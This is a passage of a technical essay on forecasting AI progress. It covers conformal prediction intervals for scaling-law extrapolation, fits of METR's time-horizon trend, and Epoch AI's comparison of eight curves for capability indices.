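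The 90% assumes that the nine old errors and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the ten is equally likely. The new error then has a one in ten chance of being the largest, so it stays within the largest old error 90% of the time. This holds even if the curve is wrong or the noise isn't normal. A bad curve produces large errors and therefore a wide interval, which is why the straight line, despite having the wrong shape, still gets a usable interval at u = 4.

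A 95% interval would need the tenth-smallest error, but there are only nine. *CLAPS* (2025), a conformal method for neural networks, handles this case with a "standard conservative convention", which in practice makes the interval unbounded. The lab would need at least 19 calibration runs for a finite 95% interval, and few labs can afford that many close to the scale they care about.

### Bryant and Liu's nested cuts

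Bryant and Liu applied a version of this to real scaling data in an appendix to their paper comparing formulas. They didn't use the bootstrap for this because its range leaves out the noise in a new result and shrinks as a lab adds runs, whether or not the formula fits those runs.

Bryant and Liu sort the runs along the axis they want to extrapolate, such as compute. They don't choose calibration runs at random, because most of those would lie between runs used in the fit and so would test interpolation. They fit the formula to the lowest 40% of runs, predict the loss of every run above that cut, and record the errors. They then repeat this with the cut at 45%, and so on up to 85%. A 90% interval leaves out 5% of the pooled errors at each end. Because they keep the signs of the errors, a formula that usually predicts too high a loss gets an interval that extends further below the prediction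 than above it.

They plotted the bands for the seven Farseer runs that lie beyond the main collection. Their own formula and Farseer's had narrow bands and forecasts close to the results. The Chinchilla formula's forecasts were too high, and its band was wider. TinyStories is hard for all the formulas to fit, and all their bands were wider there than on the Chinchilla runs. The method therefore turns some of the uncertainty about the curve's shape into wider bands, because a formula with the wrong shape has already made larger errors on the earlier cuts, and those errors widen its band.

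Bryant and Liu give no coverage rate for these bands. Seven runs would have been too few to establish one anyway.

The nested cuts also weaken the theoretical guarantee. With 400 runs, the ten cuts produce roughly 1,500 errors, but from only 240 different runs. The largest 15% of runs contribute ten errors each, and those just above the first cut contribute one. Errors on the same run from overlapping fits are nearly identical, so the position rule treats the sample as much larger than it is. The early fits use less data than the final one, which tends to make the band too wide. The pool also mixes predictions just above a cut with predictions far above it, which makes the band too narrow for a distant target. It's hard to say in advance which effect is larger.

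### Errors that grow with distance

According to *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence* (2025), the coverage guarantee requires only that errors be exchangeable. This is hard to meet in scaling forecasts because a lab extrapolates to a model larger than any it has trained, so the new error comes from a different scale than the earlier ones. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi prove their guarantee without assuming anything about the noise distribution, but this doesn't make errors at a distant scale exchangeable with errors at a nearby one.

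The guarantee also applies only to marginal coverage, which is an average over all the cases the method might face. A method with 99% coverage on nearby targets and 81% on distant ones has 90% marginal coverage if half the targets are nearby and half are distant. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) draws the same distinction and adds that conformal intervals don't control extrapolation outside the range of the calibration data.

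The example lab wants a forecast for u = 6, three decades past its original runs. The straight line predicts 1.99. If the lab widens this in each direction by the 4.2% it measured at u = 4, it gets 1.91 to 2.08, nearly the same as the usual interval of 1.91 to 2.09 that failed before. The true loss is 2.21, above both intervals. The line's systematic error grows from 2.7% at u = 4 to 10.3% at u = 6, and none of the nine calibration runs could have shown that growth.

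*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Image Regression Models* (2026) describes scaled conformal prediction, a possible repair that widens the interval where uncertainty is higher. The lab could divide each error by the straight line's standard error at that scale, then multiply by the standard error at the target. The interval would widen to 1.88–2.12 but still miss the held-out result, because the standard error is only 1.46 times larger at u = 6 than at u = 4, while the systematic error from the wrong shape is almost four times larger.

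Matching the distance works much better here. Suppose the lab also had four runs from u = −3 to u = 0, from the same true curve. A straight line fitted to those runs would predict a loss 9.6% too low at u = 3, three decades past the largest of them, which is close to the 10.3% error at u = 6. Correcting the forecast upward by 9.6% brings it to 2.20, before any allowance for noise. This method requires another three decades of small runs, whose errors may not resemble those of large ones.

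Even matching the distances fails if the trend breaks. In the earlier example where the steepness halved at u = 4, the errors in forecasts scored on runs up to u = 3 would reflect only noise and imprecise constants, and the forecast for u = 6 would be too low by about 11%. Reusing the earlier errors can't help with that, so the lab would need errors from other trends that broke and a reason to think its own trend was similar.

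A change in the training data can be enough to make a calibrated interval unreliable. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, fitted their formula to Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and used it to predict results for the larger ones, up to 12 billion. The average error was 5.89% on one series and 10.22% on a second series trained on text with duplicates removed. An interval calibrated on the first series would probably have been too narrow for the second, even though the two are about as similar as separate training efforts get.

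If a lab tries several formulas and keeps the one with the smallest calibration errors, those errors no longer represent the errors it will see on new runs. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction*, found the resulting loss of coverage negligible for simple tuning. Picking one of three fixed formulas may well count as simple, but designing a new formula while looking at the calibration runs probably doesn't.

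### What a real coverage study would need

A study of real coverage would start from stored forecasts. Each record should contain the predicted loss, the interval with its stated probability, and the planned training recipe, all fixed before the large run starts. The study should also keep forecasts for runs whose recipe changed midway and report them separately, because dropping them would remove many of the regime changes that make long forecasts risky.

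The targets have to be independent, and a large number of runs doesn't guarantee that. The 112 expensive Farseer runs that Videau and colleagues held out share one training recipe, and each general formula was fitted only once. If the hits and misses on any two runs had a correlation of 0.5, all 112 would provide about as much information as two independent results. With a correlation of 0.1, they would provide about as much as nine. A second lab's series, with its own data and recipe, would be more informative than another hundred runs on the same grid.

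If true coverage were 90%, the coverage measured on 100 independent targets would typically be off by about 3 points, so the study could easily distinguish 90% from 61%. But it would need about 100 targets at each distance, say at 10, 100 and 1,000 times the compute of the largest fitted run, because a single average over all distances could hide a decline like the one in the table above.

Some targets would also need repeat runs. Zhang and colleagues had one result for each combination of model size and data, so their bootstrap couldn't measure the variation between identical runs. In the Muennighoff collection, which Bryant and Liu also used, 18 combinations have repeats. Their typical spread in loss is 0.027, but for three of them it is between 0.17 and 0.36, about as large as the formulas' errors on held-out runs. If an interval misses one of those three results, that might be only weak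 evidence about the curve.

The study should report widths alongside coverage, because an interval from zero to the loss of random guessing would contain nearly every result without being useful. If the study reported only coverage, a forecaster could reach 90% by giving very wide intervals for hard targets and very narrow ones for easy targets. *Are you sure?*, a 2026 survey of uncertainty methods for fitted formulas, notes that conformal intervals can become too wide to be practical when there are few calibration runs.

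Researchers could do a smaller version now with public data. Bryant and Liu already have nine sets of runs and a procedure for drawing the bands. They would only have to calibrate the bands on the runs in each set that used less compute, then count how many of the largest runs fell inside them. Nine sets would give a rough answer for short extrapolations. The records needed to test an extrapolation as long as GPT-4's, a factor of 10,000 in compute, are probably inside a few companies.

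## METR's time horizon: one record, several curves

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known record of how AI agents have improved over time. Its data are public, so outsiders have fitted their own curves to them. Because the record plots progress against calendar time, a single curve has to cover every change in what drives that progress, and it doesn't separate the effect of a new training method from that of more compute.

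### From task results to a horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) tested 12 leading models released since 2019 on 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The tasks take a person anywhere from about a second to 30 hours. The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and defined a task's human time as the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. For 21 tasks, they estimated the human time instead. Each model tried each task about eight times, and METR scored every attempt as a pass or a fail.

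The next step is to fit an S-curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β · (ln h − ln t)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are constants fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the formula gives a 50% chance of success, so h is the time horizon. The constant β sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes. With a β of 0.86, it would succeed at 20% of nine-hour tasks and 80% of 22-minute tasks, which matches the paper's finding that 80% horizons are roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

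Finally, Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against the models' release dates. This line corresponds to exponential growth, with the horizon doubling every 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240 days).

METR's analysis assumes two curves. One relates success to a task's length, and the other relates the time horizon to the date. Most of the public argument has been about the second.

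### A month of work by mid-2029

Kwa and colleagues extended the exponential to a horizon of one month, which they count as 167 working hours. Their central date is mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. You can roughly reproduce the central date by hand. A horizon of one hour in spring 2025 is 7.4 doublings short of 167 hours, and 7.4 doublings of 207 days take 4.2 years. (Starting from o3's 110 minutes instead would give the end of 2028, but o3 was well above the fitted line.)

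These numbers come from the July 2026 version of the paper, whose data still end in spring 2025. An earlier version, which didn't include o3, gave a central date of late 2029 and an interval of late 2028 to early 2031. The current version's discussion gives an interval of mid-2028 to mid-2030, which fits the stated width, but its introduction gives mid-2028 to mid-2031.

To get the interval, Kwa and colleagues perturbed their data 10,000 times for each of several sources of noise. They resampled the tasks, attempts and models, varied the task weighting and a setting of the S-curve fit, and multiplied every human time by a random factor. After each perturbation they refitted an exponential, so the interval's width does not reflect doubt about the trend's shape. In the caption of the sensitivity plot, they acknowledge that future changes in the trend and doubts about real-world relevance are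 "responsible for the majority of our uncertainty". They also fitted an exponential to the models from 2024 and 2025 alone, which allows for a different slope but not a different type of curve. This fit puts about half the probability in late 2026 and 2027.

METR's researchers also looked at other shapes. A straight line and a hyperbola fitted the horizons badly, while the exponential explained at least 96% of the variance in their logarithms. With only 12 models, they thought a formula with more constants would be more likely to overfit than to forecast well. They also pointed out that the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so the data couldn't show whether or when the trend would level off. These are fair reasons to draw an exponential, but they don't justify an interval only two years wide, and the paper warns that real forecasts will have larger errors.

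In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa stood by the trend's slope (a doubling every six or seven months) and a date of about 2030 for the one-month horizon, but not by the horizon of any particular model. METR had measured Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

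If every horizon were really half as long, the forecast date for a one-month horizon would come only one doubling later, or about seven months, but if the doubling time were twice as long, it would come about four years later.

The shape of the trend can matter even more. Kwa cited the AI Futures Project's forecast of when the first automated coder will arrive, which depends on how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. Changing that constant moves the date anywhere between 2028 and 2050, and he noted that there is little data to estimate it.

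### Four trends that fit equally well

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, measured how much the choice of curve matters. Moss used item-response theory, which exam boards use to put students and questions on a common scale. Here, each AI model gets an ability and each task gets a difficulty. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a human needs for the task, plus a random part, because tasks of the same length are not equally hard. Moss then modelled ability over time with four curves: linear (which makes the horizon grow exponentially), quadratic, a power law, and an S-curve with a ceiling.

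All four curves fit METR's data about equally well. Their scores for predicting left-out results differed by at most about 6 points, which Moss treats as too small a difference to choose between them. But leaving out single results mostly tests interpolation, where the curves agree. The table shows when three of them reach a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years.

| Ability trend | One month: mean date | 95% range | 125 years: mean date | 95% range |
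|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |

The saturating curve isn't in the table because it almost never reaches either threshold.

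For the one-month horizon, the three mean dates are spread over 10 months, and each range is 14 to 20 months wide. Someone who used the wrong one of these three curves would still have a reasonable chance of giving a range that contained the true date. For the 125-year horizon, the means are spread over 31 months, but the linear trend's range is only 28 months wide and starts a year and a half after the quadratic trend's mean date. If the saturating curve is right, all three ranges are wrong for both horizons.

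Moss's month seems to be a calendar month of about 730 hours, rather than METR's 167 working hours. Under Moss's linear trend, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months. If it reached 167 hours in September 2028, it would have been only 42 minutes in November 2025, when METR measured Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours. A 730-hour month gives three hours, which is much closer. On that reading, Moss's linear trend would reach METR's 167 hours around December 2027, a year and a half before the paper's central date. Both trends are exponential, and their dates differ because they were fitted to different sets of models.

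Moss also tried a curve on which ability becomes infinite at some finite date. The data didn't move that date at all from Moss's starting assumption. They also didn't support growth slower than exponential, at least within the power-law family. Moss warns that all the ranges are too narrow because the fits treat the human completion times as exactly known.

Kwa replied in the comments that METR has data going back to 2019 and Moss had used only the newer part. Kwa guessed that the linear trend and a power law slightly faster than linear would fit the full record best. Moss refitted the four curves to all the data and found their scores even closer together, within about 3 points. But including the older models introduced a kink that no single smooth trend fit well. Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves, described in the next section, tests for this kind of kink.

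Moss also claimed that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, because they describe a task of typical difficulty for its length. A model is less likely to succeed on a random task of that length, since hard tasks lower the average success rate by more than easy ones raise it. Kwa answered that METR's S-curve is fitted to all the tasks at each length, so it already allows for much of this. Moss withdrew that part of the criticism, but they still disagreed about the numbers. For what was probably Opus 4.5, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 42 minutes, while Moss estimated about 110 minutes for a typical task and about 5 for a random one. Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar analysis and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss's were so short partly because the fit mixed tasks that people had completed with tasks whose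 length someone had guessed.

Moss says that this affects the forecast dates by no more than about a year. But in Moss's table, the linear trend's date for a one-month time horizon at 80% success moves by 20 months, from February 2029 for a typical task to October 2030 for a random one.

### An S-curve past its midpoint

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that the slowdown might already have begun. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025, and found that its inflection point, after which growth slows, was on 6 June 2025. Kwa and colleagues had also tried an S-curve, but reported an inflection point far in the future.

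Much of the disagreement probably comes from how each team measured error. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts the same for any model. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself. A 10% error on o3 is 11 minutes, which adds 121 to the total squared error. A tenfold error on GPT-2, whose horizon was about two seconds, adds less than 0.1. The early models, where the exponential growth is most obvious, therefore barely affect the fit, and the curve mainly follows the last few points.

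If the horizons are in minutes, the S-curve's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But this comparison favors the S-curve, which was fitted to minimize that error, while the exponential wasn't. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two aren't directly comparable. They also say that their curve isn't meant as a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth is plausible.

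Their second formula is more interesting because it allows for changes of regime. It treats a model's horizon as the product of two technologies, the base model and the training that teaches it to reason at length, each with its own S-curve. Ge and colleagues prove that, in a simplified version, a product of staggered S-curves grows roughly exponentially as long as new ones keep starting, then levels off after the last. On this view, extending METR's straight line means assuming that breakthroughs will keep arriving at a regular pace. The fit put the base model's inflection in November 2024 and that of reasoning in June 2026. The paper's two formulas, fitted to the same 15 models, therefore give dates a year apart for the start of the last slowdown.

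The single S-curve failed almost immediately. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection, and o3, released seven weeks before the curve's inflection date, had a horizon of under two hours, which puts the ceiling at very roughly four hours. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in the same month as the paper, and METR measured its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had enlarged its task set by then, but the change was modest compared with the threefold gap between the measurement and the ceiling.

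### How human time converts to difficulty

The 12-hour figure also depended on an assumed curve. METR had corrected a setting that made its S-curves too shallow, which shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Barry then reviewed the choices behind the horizon estimates in a March 2026 note for METR.

Even the best models sometimes fail a task that takes a person a minute. METR's S-curve gives such failures almost no probability, so a few of them make the fitted curve shallower, which moves its 50% point to longer tasks. Barry tested this by counting every task under 15 minutes as passed for Opus 4.6. The model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its results.

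He then tried about ten other ways of relating success to task length. For Opus 4.6, they gave horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5. A version with the same slope for every model predicted held-out tasks best. Other choices mattered as much:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | Falls to about 7 hours |
| Correct for noise in the human times | Falls to about 7.5 hours (very uncertain) |
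| Do both | Falls to about 5.5 hours |
| Cap all task lengths at 8 hours | Falls by 10 to 15% |

Most of these changes stay inside the interval METR had already published. That interval is wide because it allows for chance in the selection of tasks, which Barry considers the largest source of uncertainty. The suite had about 230 tasks and none over 30 hours, so there was little data to constrain the curve for long tasks for a model as capable as Opus 4.6. Even the lowest figures in his note are just over five hours, so none of his corrections is consistent with a four-hour ceiling.

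Errors like these change the dates much less than the horizons. Cutting Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7.5 removes about two-thirds of a doubling, which is less than three months of progress at Moss's 4.3-month pace. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by carrying the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The check did not test whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest professionals, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and could change the slope. None of this tests whether an exponential is the right curve.

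METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a person, so every tenfold increase in length adds the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) replaced the straight line with a flexible curve that can bend but never fall, and fitted it to 228 tasks and 26 AI models. The curve was close to straight in most places but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means that tasks that take a person half an hour were barely harder for AI models than tasks that take a few minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

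Their horizons also predicted held-out results better than METR's method across a range of scoring rules, and differed most from METR's in and around the flat stretch. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But horizons rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to 39 minutes for o1 at the end of 2024, and a good part of the record comes from models crossing the flat stretch, where a given gain in ability lengthens the horizon most. Forecasts that extrapolate ability should probably give those years less weight.

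The harder problem is that a fitted conversion curve can be checked only up to the length of the longest task, which in this suite is 30 hours. Dates for a 125-year horizon depend on the conversion staying straight for tasks tens of thousands of times longer than any METR had.

### Twenty-seven hours in November 2026

METR has since replaced much of the suite. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

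| Source of the estimate | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| One hour in March 2025, doubling every seven months | About 7 hours |
| The same, with doubling times of 166 to 240 days | 6 to 13 hours |
| Moss's linear trend, if a month means 730 hours | About 21 hours |
| Ge and colleagues' single S-curve | At most about 4 hours |
| METR's measurement | Up to 27 hours |

Taken at face value, the result is almost four times the value projected from the seven-month trend, which puts AI progress about 13 months ahead of the trend. It is twice the upper end of the range implied by the paper's interval for the doubling time.

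The change of tasks makes "at face value" a large assumption, though. If we combine the old and new measurements, the horizon rose from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February to 27 for the best models in November. That is a doubling in about eight months, which would be a sharp slowdown and contradicts the 3.6 months that METR reports. Working back from 27 hours at METR's new pace gives only about 4 hours for February. An hour on the new tasks may be harder than an hour on the old ones, or Opus 4.6's 12 hours may have been too high, as Barry's corrections suggest. Progress may also have slowed in recent months, but I think the other two explanations are likelier. In any case, the reported doubling time is better evidence about the trend than a comparison of levels between suites.

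The 27-hour figure also applies only to tasks that a computer can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update included some tasks that call for judgement, and the models were weaker at them. For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The horizon has always depended on the kind of task. In his January note, Kwa cited follow-up work in which horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

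The 2025 forecast of a one-month horizon hasn't resolved yet. Going from 27 hours to one month (167 hours) takes 2.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach one month around September 2027, nearly a year before the 80% interval begins. The date would fall inside the interval only if the doubling time immediately returned to seven months or more, and it would have to be about a year for mid-2029 to be right. So the forecast will probably be too late and its interval too narrow, because the slope changed in a way that the resampling couldn't represent.

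A steeper exponential has done well. Moss's linear trend came close to the new figure, although 3.6 months is just below the 95% range of 3.7 to 5.1 months that Moss gave for its doubling time. The gap could be a hint of the acceleration in the quadratic and power-law trends, or just an effect of the new tasks. Data from the coming year should make the trends easier to tell apart. To reach 730 hours by November 2027, the quadratic trend's mean date, horizons would have to double every two and a half months on average from now on.

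Other curves that level off remain possible even though one S-curve has failed. Moss's saturating trend levels off somewhere below a month, so a horizon of 27 hours is consistent with it. Ge and colleagues' two-part formula allows less than a fourfold increase after June 2026, since each S-curve past its midpoint can at most double. If horizons have been doubling every 3.6 months since then, they will pass that limit in January 2027. Early in 2026, the essay *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of computing budgets. The November figure shows no slowdown yet.

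### Cotra's forecast and her early revision

Forecasters can also set an interval by judgment instead of taking it from a fit. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) describes a forecast that Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, made on 14 January 2026 of the longest horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by December. Recent progress might have been faster than that trend, so she raised her median to 24 hours. She put the 20th percentile at about 15 hours and the 80th at about 40. Most of that width came from doubt about which trend applied, which METR's interval had left out.

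Seven weeks later she decided that the forecast was much too low. Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. Cotra didn't take that number literally, but the suite had 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. With ten months to go, she no longer found it plausible that models would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. Her new guess was over 100 hours, though she doubted that METR could build hard enough tasks in time to measure it.

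If the 27-hour figure counts, her January forecast was very good and her March revision made it worse. But she was forecasting horizons on tasks like those in the old suite. If Opus 4.6 really had a 12-hour horizon on those tasks, and horizons then doubled every 3.6 months, the best models would now have a horizon of about 75 hours, which is outside her January range and much closer to her revised guess. I don't think we can tell from the published numbers which of her two forecasts was better.

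Cotra also questioned whether horizons of many weeks mean much. An hour of debugging is nearly impossible to split among several people, but a project that takes one person months usually divides into pieces of a week or two. An AI system that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might then manage far longer projects by handing out the pieces and keeping good records, though she expected this to work only in part. In Nguyen and Fithian's terms, the conversion from human time to difficulty would have a second flat stretch beyond the longest tasks in the old suite. Horizons would rise sharply as models crossed it, even if their underlying ability kept improving at a steady rate.

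## The acceleration of 2024 and Epoch AI's test of eight curves

The kink that Moss found in METR's record also appears in other measures of AI progress. It falls around when developers began training models to reason at length before answering, so it looks like a change in the underlying trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for such a change by fitting eight curves to four measures of progress and checking how well each curve predicted later models.

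The first measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds from 41 benchmarks. Many models have been tested on more than one benchmark, and these overlaps show which benchmarks are harder. A model gets a higher score for doing well on the hard ones. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) fixed at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. The second measure is the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. The third is an index like the first, but built only from mathematics benchmarks. The fourth comes from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools.

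In the formulas below, y is the score and t is the time in years since the first model in the record.

| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Constant within each group |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet at a break | Constant, or changes once |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c · ln t) | Rises slowly |
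| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Rises, faster for larger p |
| Exponential | y = a + b · e^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

For METR's horizons, which are already logarithms, a straight line means exponential growth, and an exponential means that the doubling time itself keeps shrinking.

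Epoch AI scored the curves with an expanding window. For the capabilities index, it fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024, measured the error on later ones, added one more model to the fit, and repeated this to the end of the record. Before running the comparison, it chose the error on models released within six months of the cutoff as the main score. It also prepared the data in four ways, one of which prevents a burst of releases from looking like faster progress, and the main conclusions held in all four.

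Three of the measures had accelerated: the capabilities index, METR's horizons and the mathematics index. Across those three, splitting reasoning models from the others gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast. But on any one measure, several of the accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the test couldn't determine the rate of growth.

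WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Reasoning models may have gained less there because developers haven't aimed their recent training at tasks with so few attempts and no tools. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break would have been hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

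### A line drawn in August 2024

Five models, from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, set records on the capabilities index between March 2023 and August 2024. A straight line through the scores that Epoch AI published for them in September 2026 rises by 2.3 points a year. The table compares the line's forecasts and their usual prediction intervals with the scores of three later models that set records.

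| Model | Release date | Forecast | 90% interval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 129.2 | 125.6 to 132.8 | 136.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 129.8 | 125.8 to 133.8 | 142.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 133.2 | 125.8 to 140.6 | 162.5 |

The first reasoning model was already outside the interval. Imprecise scores don't explain the misses. GPT-4's score has the most influence on the slope, and its 90% range is 121 to 130. If its true score was 121, the forecast for June 2026 rises by about 10 points but is still almost 20 points too low. Including models from before 2023 doesn't raise the forecast enough either. With them, the earlier trend was about 8 points a year, or 11 at the top of its 90% range, and extending those slopes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives 146 to 152 for June 2026.

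The interval's width comes from the scatter of five models around a line. All five were built without this kind of reasoning training, so the scatter doesn't reflect the effect of a different training method. A piecewise line would have been no better, because there was no second segment to fit. To estimate the probability of a steeper trend, forecasters would have needed to know what the labs were working on.

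Even after the first reasoning models came out, the new slope was hard to estimate. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on the same day, so their scores showed a jump but couldn't be used to calculate a slope. A line from o1-mini to o1, released three months later, rises at 23 points a year. Adding the next record, Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, lowers the slope to 14.5, close to the 14 that Epoch AI now reports for reasoning models. That agreement was lucky, since the 90% interval for a slope based on those three scores runs from −15 to 44.

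The split also depends on a label that nobody had reason to attach to models in early 2024. Epoch AI classifies seven early models, and every model released after GPT-4.5 (February 2025), as reasoning models. A forecaster who already has the label can easily draw two lines. The expanding-window test doesn't remove this advantage, because the reasoning line has no data until reasoning models exist, so the split's good score can only have come from predicting what happened after the break.

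### Was reasoning the cause?

An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dated the break without using the label. It fitted two connected lines to 17 record-setting models from December 2021 to December 2025. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. Two lines fitted better than one in 80 to 90% of resamples, depending on how heavily the criterion penalised the extra constants. But the 90% interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024, ending before o1-preview came out in September.

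This doesn't rule out reasoning models as the cause. The two lines had to meet, so the fit couldn't represent a jump. On the September 2026 trends, reasoning models started about 4.7 points above the others. A bend that adds 7 points a year takes eight months to add that much, so a fit without a jump would naturally put the break too early.

The scores of non-reasoning models are harder to explain. Their best score barely moved between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, from 126.2 to 126.5. Over the following year it rose by 11 points, to 137.6 for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's figure of 6 points a year for these models is therefore an average of a flat year and a fast one, although GPT-4's wide range means that the first year may not have been quite so flat. Something seems to have sped up progress in models that didn't reason at length, too. Epoch AI acknowledges that the split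 between reasoning and non-reasoning models isn't clean, because developers also began using more reinforcement learning and more compute for each answer within the same few months.

The disputed cause of the speed-up matters for forecasting. If it was a one-off change, the new trend may stay linear until the next such change. If several things were gradually accelerating together, a smooth curve such as the quadratic is more plausible, and its forecasts soon become much higher than a straight line's.

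### Six months and five years

A six-month test is a sensible way to compare forecasts for the next few releases, but it can't show which curve will hold over longer periods. Suppose one curve for the capabilities index rises by 14 points a year, and another starts at the same level and slope but adds an extra 2t² points after t years. After six months they differ by half a point. Record-setting reasoning models typically fall about 1.2 points above or below their own trend line, so a half-point difference would be too small to detect. After five years the straight line has risen by 70 points and the other curve by 120, while the hyperbola could have become infinite.

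So the split's success is weak evidence for a straight line through 2031. A five-year straight line also assumes there won't be another break, even though the split did best by allowing for one.

The shape of the curve also depends on how the index is scaled. *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where the size of each step depends on modelling assumptions, so a rise from 130 to 140 may not be the same improvement as one from 150 to 160. Stretching part of such a scale can turn a straight line into an accelerating curve, or the reverse. It can't remove a jump or a sudden change of slope, so the break is somewhat more trustworthy than the choice among smooth curves. But with so few record-setting models, a sudden change of slope can look much the same as a gradual one.

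### The index in autumn 2026

In September 2026, Epoch AI calculated 90% prediction intervals for the reasoning trend. It refitted a straight line to 500 resampled sets of scores, then added the scatter of models around each line. The intervals therefore account for uncertainty in the scores and the slope, but not for the possibility that the trend bends.

In the first two months, progress appeared to slow and then accelerate. At the start of September, the record was still the 162.5 set in June, while the trend had risen to 165. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 174, up from the previous high of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The trend for that date was 167.9, so Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of it.

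The top of the 90% interval for 9 November was 173.9. Fable 5.2's published score of 174 could be inside or outside it depending on rounding, and the scale isn't stable enough to settle the question. Epoch AI had just changed how it calculates the index, which Bogaart and colleagues say moved the scores of stronger models by about a point on average. GPT-6 Astra's November score was three points higher than the 166 that Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported when the model first topped the index. A revision of that size could put Fable 5.2 well above the interval or comfortably inside it.

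Bogaart and colleagues call Fable 5.2's result "just one data point", but note that AI's growing contribution to AI research could speed up progress. GPT-6.2 Astra has since joined it at the top of the index. That makes a steeper trend a little more likely, but two models released within days of each other are weak evidence of a second break. A record score on the index also doesn't translate directly into useful work. Hong (2026) tested both models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and neither met Epoch's standard for an employee.

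### If compute growth slows

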